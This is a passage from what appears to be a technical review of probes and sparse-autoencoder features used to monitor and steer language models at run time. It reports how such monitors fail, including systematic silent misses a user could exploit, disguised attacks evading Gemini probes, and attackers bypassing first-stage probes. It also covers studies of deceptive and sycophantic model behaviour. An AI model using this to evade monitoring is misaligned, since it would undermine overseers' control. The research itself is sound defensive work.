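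One cause is that several sets of directions can describe the same region equally well. Suppose an activation in a two-dimensional region is at (3, 0). A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives readings of 3 and 0. A second dictionary, turned by 45 degrees, gives about 2.1 and 2.1. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but a gate that fires when the first reading is above 2.5 would fire only with the first dictionary.

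*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. They fired less often than the stable features, contributed less to reconstruction, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments.

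The more important features therefore seem fairly reproducible, at least in GPT-2. This rate isn't directly comparable with the lower one from Paulo and Belrose, which comes from another model and a much larger dictionary. Rare behaviours are again a concern, because their features may be among the unstable ones. The two SAEs in the SmolLM2 audit also left quite different information gaps with eight features, although they differed only in their random initialisation.

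The training data matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites a refusal feature that was found with chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. The risk comes when a developer retrains the SAE, perhaps for a new model version, and assumes that the old feature still has an equivalent. None of this changes the readings of a fixed SAE.

### Features against ordinary probes

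The practical alternative to an SAE feature is a linear probe on the full activation. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes.

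With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels, where a small set of meaningful features might have helped. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression usually did better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

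Some earlier results in favour of SAEs seem to have come from weak comparisons. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest value over all tokens, instead of its value at the last token, the share of tasks on which SAE probes were the best method rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to runtime control, the detection of harmful intent in user prompts. The training set had 4,046 examples. The test on new data used jailbreaks that were not in the training set, along with harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat a prompt in capitals. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data similar to the training set and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A set of about 20 features fit it but did noticeably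 worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the features and the probe.

A gate on one named feature resembles the single-feature version, which did worst. The SAE may be only part of the reason. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts rather than one that the model represents separately, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal SAE would beat a probe at detecting it. They lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, partly because of these results.

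Later work has mostly supported ranking linear probes above SAE features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, every concept is a linear direction by construction, which should suit SAEs well, yet logistic probes reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap for images, with an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of features, though the classifier had more supervision. The paper also warns that a feature may raise few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs simply because it rarely fires on them.

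*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes, like SAEs, failed on combinations of concepts absent from training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that tests with clean labels and little change in the data may underestimate how well SAE features work in practice. This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested with wrong labels, and both 2025 studies tested changes in the data.

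### What features are good for

Because SAE training needs no labels, features can reveal patterns nobody was looking for, including flaws in a probe's training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark feature. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. They corrected the data before the comparison, so the linear probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE.

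Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a period. They also used a feature for ungrammatical text to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They later found the same problems with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest. Features are still convenient for this work because public tools already provide labels and examples for them.

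Newer designs reduce some failures. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first with a small set of features and then with larger sets that include it. If the small set has no feature for *short*, the "starts with S" feature has to fire on that word to keep the error down, which discourages absorption. Smith and colleagues regarded this as substantial progress, and the design gave the best features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, despite poorer reconstruction. But it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of directions in Korznikov and colleagues' more crowded data, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries more reproducible by collecting features from many training runs and keeping those that recurred most often, with little loss in reconstruction.

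### Silent misses at run time

At run time, a false alarm usually leaves evidence. The controller can log each intervention, and users may complain about a strange answer. A developer would quickly notice a feature that fires on 96% of tokens. But if a feature fails to fire when it should, the gate does nothing and the log looks the same as for a harmless request.

Absorption is especially troublesome because its misses are systematic. Suppose a feature has 90% recall and a harmful answer mentions the concept five times. If the misses were random and independent, the chance of missing all five mentions would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But if the missing 10% is one particular substance with its own feature, and the answer mentions only that substance, the gate misses all five. Checking more tokens does not help, and a user who discovers the gap can exploit it repeatedly. A feature that works only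 in English would leave the same kind of gap for every French request.

Missing concepts and split features also cause silent misses. Wrong labels can cause both misses and false alarms. Retraining the dictionary can disable a gate that previously worked. A large reconstruction error could warn that the features are missing something, but it would not catch absorption, because the reconstruction may still be perfect.

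An average F1 can hide all of these gaps, so a developer has to test recall separately for each language, topic and specific case that matters. Chanin and colleagues looked for misses by collecting the tokens that a linear probe classified correctly but on which the feature did not activate. A developer could run the same comparison on live traffic and have a person review a sample of the disagreements. But this requires a trained probe for the concept, and a developer who has one could connect it to the gate in place of the feature.

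## How well probes decide when to intervene

A developer can use a trained probe to flag requests or to trigger steering while the model is answering. Flagging is easier because it requires only one decision per request and leaves the model's activations unchanged.

### Flagging attacks on Gemini

By January 2026, Google was running probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The training data contained fairly short prompts, including attacks, ordinary requests, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The test data also included prompts of up to a million tokens, in which a short request came before, after or inside a large body of code. Several probe designs that worked on short prompts failed on the long ones.

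The cause is the way a probe combines its token scores into one score for the prompt. The simplest design takes the mean over all n tokens:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when the mean score of its tokens is above 0, and that the 200 tokens of an attack score 5 each while harmless tokens score −1. In a 400-token prompt, the mean is 2 and the probe catches the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same attack raises the mean only from −1 to −0.9987, so the probe misses it.

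An attention probe uses a weighted mean and learns which tokens deserve more weight:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and q and v are learned vectors. If each attack token has 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack makes up 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 2% in the long one, so training only on short prompts would not reveal the problem.

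Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design drops the averaging. Each of several heads, with its own vector vₖ, takes its highest token score, and the probe adds up these maxima:

s = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ·yⱼ)

If a probe uses the highest token score instead of an average, harmless text can't dilute an attack, but a longer prompt gives more chances for some harmless token to score high. A compromise is to take attention-weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and use the highest, so a single odd token usually counts for less. Kramár and colleagues selected this rolling-window probe for their further tests.

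They set every threshold on short prompts, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error rates were:

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of token scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 44.8% |
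| Rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Choosing a better design reduced error far more than picking the best of 100 random starts, which usually gained only about 0.3 percentage points. In typical runs, the weighted error was 6.4% for the simple mean and 2.5% for the best design.

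The disguised attacks are short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story, and every detector in the table missed at least a fifth of them. The rolling-window probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, so most of its flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare. It flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its false alarms often affect people doing legitimate security work.

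### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompt. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between.

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is large even if the accuracy is only equal.

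In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained low-compute linear probes to detect requests about biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. One of these probes keeps a running average of the token scores, in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches. A similar probe in the Gemini study flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, so the design did not work well on very long inputs.

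Cunningham and colleagues also used probes as the first stage before an expensive classifier. If a share f of harmless prompts passes to the second stage, the cost per harmless prompt is:

C = C₁ + f·C₂

If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and sends it f = 5% of inputs, the two stages together use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. In their tests, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the probe removed some of the classifier's false alarms.

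An attacker can bypass the second stage by getting a low score from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues did not test attackers who targeted the probes, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

### A gate that was almost always open

All of these monitors read the prompt before the model answers. A gate on steering has to work during the answer, often at every token, and it is useful only if the steering helps. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied both requirements with medical exam questions.

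Llama 3.1 8B answered each multiple-choice question ten times. Liu classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. Nearly all wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens. The overthinking errors looked like good targets for steering because the model usually got those questions right.

A probe on the last token of finished answers separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 66.7% from always guessing "other". It detected 34% of the overthinking errors and correctly classified 90% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 62.3%. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, so most of the signal appears while the model writes.

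Liu then steered the model with fixed directions in 29 set-ups, varying the source of the direction, the layers and the strength. On the test set of 1,273 questions, none reliably improved accuracy, and the worst lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. A single test could easily have missed a gain of 2.5 points, but a gain of that size would probably have shown up in at least one of the 29. In three set-ups that Liu examined more closely, steering did change 38–56% of the answers.

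One reason may be that the overthinking direction overlaps with activity the model needs for correct answers. Removing this direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. A small learned network, which can change each activation differently, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the null result applies to fixed directions rather than to every edit.

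The probe's score on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002), so a gate that turns steering on when the score is bad would not pick out the questions that steering helps.

Liu tested gates directly on 300 questions. A second probe estimated the chance that the answer was correct, and the software steered the model at tokens where this estimate was low. Baseline accuracy was 60%.

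| When the software steered | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At every token | 39 | 63 | −8.0 |
| Estimate below 0.5 | 37 | 46 | −3.0 |
| Estimate below 0.5, along the probe's own direction | 38 | 37 | +0.3 |
| Estimate below 0.3 | 35 | 31 | +1.3 |
| Strength scaled by the estimate | 45 | 37 | +2.7 |

Only the loss from steering at every token was statistically significant. The gates seem to have reduced that loss, but none produced a reliable gain.

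The gate was open at 93% of the tokens in the middle of answers with a threshold of 0.5, and at 61% with a threshold of 0.3. These estimates cannot be well calibrated. The model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so the average estimate should be near 0.6. But because 93% of the estimates were below 0.5, the average could not exceed 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.535, even if all the others were 1. The comparison is rough, because long answers contribute more tokens, but the actual average was probably well below this limit.

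The probe was trained on final tokens, when the reasoning is complete and the model has chosen an answer. Mid-sentence tokens probably differ from these in many ways unrelated to correctness, and such differences can push nearly all the scores to one side of a threshold. An AUROC computed on final tokens does not show whether this happens.

The probe for correctness was more useful at the end of the answer, where it had been trained. On the full test set, a version of it had an AUROC of 0.610, which is low but better than five simple measures of the model's uncertainty. When the system withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 72.7% without withholding any answers, but used ten times the compute.

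### A gate that missed every case that needed it

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports a worse failure in a tiny transformer with 25.7 million parameters. The model reads data from a small artificial world and predicts the effect of changing one variable. In some worlds the correlations are misleading, as when people who take a medicine are sicker than those who don't, even though the medicine helps. On new worlds of this kind, the model's answers follow the misleading correlation, although a probe can read the true causal structure from its activations.

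Xun first located the problem by copying activations from a run with the misleading evidence removed into the middle layers, which restored 89% of the desired change at the best site. Xun then designed a gated system that would work without such a copy. A linear probe scored each problem, and the system steered only if the score exceeded a threshold. Xun fixed the criteria for success before collecting any test data.

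Calibration used 40 worlds, 9 of which needed steering. On the validation cases, the gate never fired on an ordinary world, and it caught half of the worlds that needed help. On the test data, the results were:

- On ordinary worlds, where no steering was needed, the gate fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of answers, depending on the random seed. The limit that Xun had set in advance was 2%.
- On worlds with misleading correlations, it fired on none of 2,400 answers.

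Reversing the rule would not have fixed the gate, which would then have fired on every answer that needed intervention but also on about 93% of those that did not.

Calibration missed this partly because the samples were small. The 40 worlds were split into groups of 24, 8 and 8, so a group of eight would contain about six ordinary worlds and two that needed steering. A gate that raises false alarms on 7% of ordinary worlds would raise none on six independent ones about 65% of the time (0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65). Catching half of the worlds that needed steering may mean catching one out of two.

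More calibration data of the same kind might have revealed the false alarms, but not necessarily the misses. According to Xun, the probe had learned to recognise the unusual worlds in the calibration set rather than the need for intervention, and the unusual worlds in the test set looked different. An earlier, more flexible probe for the same distinction had already done badly on a stricter test. Its AUROC was 0.962 on familiar families of worlds but 0.366, worse than random ranking, on the worst family that Xun left out of training. This drop was larger than the one Bajwa and Poesio found for their deception probe. Leaving out whole families imitates deployment better than a random split does.

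The failure was also easy to overlook in the results. Because the gate never opened on the worlds where steering was needed, the system gave the same answers on them as the original model. It also passed two of the five tests, which checked that steering did no harm. Xun first logged that the intervention had no effect, and only later found from the individual records that no intervention had taken place. Xun therefore recommends reporting how often a gate fires on the target data, alongside the usual measures of accuracy.

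A better gate alone would not have met the target. When Xun removed the gate and steered on every problem, the model's constant pull towards the misleading answer fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still well above the target of 0.08. The results show that a gate can have a clean calibration result and still never work. But they come from one very small model on an artificial task, so they are weak evidence of how often larger systems fail in this way.

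### Gates that worked

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, had more success with AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft the user means, even though there is only one. Qwen2.5 3B asked needless questions on 84% of unambiguous requests.

The gate used two probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. One predicted whether the request was ambiguous, and the other predicted whether the model was about to ask a question. The system steered only if the probes predicted a clear request and an upcoming question. It made a single edit at that token and no edits during the reply.

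In three runs with 200 new scenarios each, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. In each run, the agent asked two to four fewer legitimate questions, out of about 93, and acted on the ambiguous requests instead. Instructing the agent not to ask unnecessary questions made things worse. A simulated supervisor, which watched only some of the episodes, had to step in more often in all three runs.

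On Gemma 2 2B, Zavattari and colleagues found that the steering direction mattered less than they had expected. They compared a direction from the probe for upcoming questions with a "style" direction, the difference between the model's activations when told always to ask questions and when told never to ask them. With the same gate, the style direction reduced the supervisor's workload by 89% and the probe's direction by 63%. They concluded that the selectivity came from the gate and that the best direction depended on the model.

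This is plausible, because in a separate test the style direction turned all 76 needless questions into actions. Without a gate, an intervention that strong would probably suppress many legitimate questions too. But the comparison varied the direction and kept the gate fixed, so it does not measure how much the gate contributed.

The ambiguity probe also shows that a probe can be useful in a gate even if steering along its direction has almost no effect. When Zavattari and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations strongly towards "unambiguous", this removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions. Qwen's activations differed between clear and ambiguous requests, but whether it asked a question did not depend on that difference. The gate could still use the difference to choose which questions to suppress.

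This gate had several advantages over the gates that failed. It made one decision per request, at the same token position it was trained on. The training and test scenarios came from the same simple environment, where each clear request was paired with an ambiguous one in identical words. The second probe also needed training examples from agents that sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted directly, and only five of the thirteen model families did both. The probes would probably lose some accuracy in a less controlled setting.

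Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used a gate at every token. They gave models maths problems, some of them unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. Models often invent answers to the unsolvable ones. One probe predicted whether the problem was unsolvable, and another predicted whether the model would say so. For Qwen3 4B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.831.

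Steering Qwen3 4B at every token towards saying "unsolvable" raised the share of solvable problems it declined to solve from 1% to between 60% and 80% at high strengths. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the first probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. They report that this sharply reduced the damage while the model still recognised many unsolvable problems. Steering along both probes' directions together gave the best results.

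The threshold of 0.5 may need to change in other settings. Unsolvable problems supplied 81% of the probe's training examples. Unless the training corrected for this, a token equally typical of solvable and unsolvable problems would get a 0.81 probability of coming from an unsolvable one, which would open the gate. The gate would close only if the token was more than about 4.3 times as typical of a solvable problem as of an unsolvable one. Most users probably ask about problems that have solutions, so a deployed system would need a higher threshold.

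### Comparing a gate with random skipping

A gate reduces the amount of steering as well as choosing where to steer. If steering does harm, less of it should do less harm, even if the gate chooses badly. Some of the improvement in the studies by Liu and by Xiros and colleagues could have come just from steering less.

A probe that decides when to steer adds something only if it does better than skipping steering at random at the same rate. Suppose steering at every opportunity lowers accuracy by 4 points, and using a probe to skip a quarter of the opportunities reduces that loss to 3 points. If harm is proportional to the amount of steering, skipping a quarter at random would also reduce the loss to 3 points.

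*VERS* includes this control for its gate. The gate pauses the steering against self-doubt when a probe predicts a check that would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probe runs at each paragraph break and had an AUROC of 0.84. Each pause covered the break that triggered it and the next three.

The test compared the gate with random skipping, which left the same share of paragraph breaks unsteered, on 400 difficult maths questions with four attempts each. Accuracy was 1.0 point lower with the gate (95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher). The gate saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for random skipping. It may have paused steering mainly where the model was about to write a long check, whether or not the check was useful, which would explain the smaller savings.

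Useful checks, which turn a wrong answer into a right one, were also rare. They made up only 1.8% of the episodes of self-doubt in 1,000 unsteered solutions to other maths questions. Many paragraph breaks aren't followed by self-doubt, so fewer than 1.8% of breaks are followed by a useful check. The probe fired at about 10% of its readings on unsteered reasoning. If useful checks were about as common in that reasoning, fewer than one in five of the probe's firings could have preceded one, even if it had caught them all.

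## Why detecting a behaviour does not mean controlling it

A gate needs a probe that can tell cases apart, while steering needs a direction that the rest of the model responds to. Many systems use one vector for both, as activation capping does. This works only if the direction that best separates the activations also changes the output, which it often doesn't.

### Reading and writing directions

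Let F(h) be a number that describes the model's output, such as the log-probability of a refusal. If a controller adds a small amount α of a direction d, the output changes by about:

F(h + αd) − F(h) ≈ α d·∇F(h)

The gradient ∇F(h) measures how much the output changes when each coordinate of the activation h changes slightly. Training a probe does not use this gradient, so the probe's weight vector w can put weight on any coordinate that correlates with the label, including those that later layers do not use.

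Suppose an activation has two coordinates. It is (1, 1) when the model is about to refuse and (0, 0) otherwise, and later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe that reads only the first coordinate always predicts refusal correctly. But if a controller adds 1 to that coordinate, changing (0, 0) to (1, 0), the probe's score rises from 0 to 1 and the output stays the same. The two coordinates are always equal in the unedited data, so that data would look the same if later layers used only the first one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a similar example and proves that scores calculated from ordinary activations and outcomes cannot, in general, determine the effect of an edit.

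Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel out topic variation, but this tilt can make the direction worse for steering. Suppose the behaviour b moves the activation along (1, 0) and the topic t moves it along (1, 1), so the activation is (b + t, t). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves b, which makes (1, −1) the best reading direction. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises b by 2 and lowers t by 1, so the controller changes the topic as well. If both classes cover the same topics, the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along it changes only the behaviour, but reading along it gives b + t, which mixes in the topic.

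The best layer for detecting a behaviour can also differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, probes work best where the information has become fully separable, while steering works best earlier, before the model has settled on a token and while more layers remain to amplify the edit. One of the models, MiniCPM, was best steered at a later layer than this explanation predicts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering with SAE features gets harder with depth. In layer 20 of a 9B model, 2.7% of features failed to reach the required effect at any strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36.

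### Three behaviours in one model

Much of the earlier evidence for the gap between detecting and controlling a behaviour came from comparing studies that used different models and measures. Bajwa and Poesio instead ran all their tests on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with three behaviours: deception, awareness of high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). They built five probes by pairing logistic regression with three ways of pooling tokens (taking the last token, averaging over tokens, and averaging with learned attention weights) and difference of means with the first two.

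The table gives each probe's AUROC on held-out examples similar to its training data ("familiar") and on new data. The new data were role-playing scenarios for deception, real conversations for high stakes, and claims about arithmetic for sycophancy.

| Probe | Deception, familiar | Deception, new | High stakes, familiar | High stakes, new | Sycophancy, familiar | Sycophancy, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
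| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, average | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, attention | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

Deception scores fell most. In the training pairs, the assistant's words were identical and only the system prompt differed, which called the assistant either honest or deceptive. In the role-play, the honest and deceptive answers were worded differently. On a small third dataset, where the paired answers were again identical, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. With false alarms limited to 1%, a gate would have missed most cases in all the new data in the table. The best probe caught 7.8% of the deceptive answers,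 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations and 20.0% of the sycophantic replies.

Bajwa and Poesio then steered with three of the directions, leaving out the two last-token ones. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average negative activation onto the average positive one. Their main measure does not involve the model's own behaviour. The model reads a transcript that lacks the behaviour, with steering applied to the transcript's tokens, and then answers yes or no to whether the behaviour is present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is:

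(D_steered − D_negative) / (D_positive − D_negative)

A value of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that it shifted the answer as much as a real positive transcript would. On the new data, a strength of 2 gave these effects:

| Behaviour | Difference of means, average | Logistic, attention | Logistic, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| High stakes | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
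| Sycophancy | 0.40 | 0.77 | near 0 |

For deception and high stakes, the logistic probe with averaged tokens was the best detector on new data but the worst direction for steering, and the difference-of-means direction was the best for steering. For sycophancy, by contrast, the best detector was a difference of means taken at the last token, and the best direction for steering was a logistic one.

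The reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed only near the end, usually in the last content word. Averaging over tokens dilutes that difference, while the attention probe learned to put most weight on the word that differed. The last-token difference of means, which detected sycophancy best, might also have steered well, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test steering with it.

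When the model wrote its own answers under steering, the results were much weaker. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the role-play, steering along the difference of means at strength 2 left the deception rating at 6.7. In the real conversations, it raised the high-stakes rating only from 1.7 to 2.4, and coherence fell from 6.2 to 3.9. The effect was larger on familiar high-stakes prompts, where the rating rose from 4.1 to 7.5.

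For sycophancy, the two measures contradicted each other. At strength 1, the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating on arithmetic from 1.0 to 9.4, but the yes/no measure moved the other way, to −0.92. At strength 2, the rating fell back to 1.0 because the text had become incoherent. A developer who tuned the strength with the yes/no measure would have rejected the only setting that made the model much more sycophantic.

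Each rating averages only 24 answers, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Bajwa and Poesio also tried only to induce behaviours that were absent. A safety controller would usually try to suppress a behaviour that is already under way, and these results may not apply to suppression.

Difference of means isn't always the better choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference of means separated the cases best, but steering along it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. A direction built from logistic probes scored 0.530. A developer therefore can't choose a steering direction by its estimator alone and has to test candidates on the model's output.

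### Wrong answers that steering did not correct

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe that detects hallucinations could also correct them. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five larger models, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors better than the probe did, but this measure is available only once the model has started to answer.

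Steering added the difference between the mean activations for wrong and right answers at one layer, at the last position before the answer. The experiment tested three strengths in each direction, up to three standard deviations. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that the intervention may have been poorly configured. A single edit at one position might be too weak, and they did not try steering at several positions or layers at once. They report only how many answers became correct, so it is unclear whether the edits changed the answers at all.

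A third possibility is that the task was too hard for any fixed direction, because one vector cannot supply the missing facts for hundreds of different questions. It could help only where the model has stored the right answer but doesn't output it. GPT-2 Small answered 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably had not stored most of the answers.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a task that depends less on stored facts and checked that the steering had an effect. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicted whether the model would solve a logic puzzle with an AUROC of 0.758. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so puzzle difficulty alone does not explain its predictions.

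Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference of means and the gradient of a probe's score. The edits changed the output, and stronger edits had larger effects, but no method consistently improved success. One method, which trained the steering with reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. These tests were small and could have missed a modest gain. Liu's null result on medical questions, from a larger test set, is consistent with these findings.

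Detection was still useful without control. A controller needs only accurate detection to withhold an answer or send it to a person. When Kirin kept only the 70% of finished answers that a related probe scored highest, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it selected answers by length and confidence.

### Choosing dictionary features by their effects

The same gap appears with SAE features. In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

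| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts about equally well, but the difference of means had more than twice the steering score. Choosing SAE features by AUROC instead of by label greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Among the methods that add a direction, ReFT-r1 steered best. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn a single direction for both detection and steering, and its training adjusts that direction to make the desired text more likely. Asking the model to include the concept worked even better for steering.

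Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the features were badly chosen. They passed each feature's direction directly through the model's output layer to see which tokens it should promote. A feature's output score measures how well its actual effect on the model's predictions matches those tokens. In the later layers of both Gemma models, discarding features with low output scores improved steering more than discarding the same number at random.

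Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested another selection rule, which looks at how much a feature changes the model's confidence. For the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities pⱼ, they compute:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ

Wang and colleagues amplified one feature at a time, recomputed C, and preferred the features that changed it most in either direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new rule. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. They kept the best-performing subset of features for each SAE, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new concepts.

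Filtering out features that steer badly also removes some concepts from the average. That is acceptable in research meant to show that SAE features can steer, but a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour may find that no feature for it passes the filter.

### Predicting effects in advance

Testing every feature on generated text is slow, so researchers in several studies have looked for faster ways to predict which features will steer well. Interpretability is a weak predictor. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured both their interpretability, meaning how well a language model could predict when their features fire, and how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so when two SAEs were compared, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time.

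Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from feature selection (correlation −0.069, 95% interval −0.202 to 0.067). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering performance widens among features that steer well. This claim is stronger than the test supports, because they measured gains in per cent, and an SAE with a low initial score can make a large percentage gain and still steer poorly.

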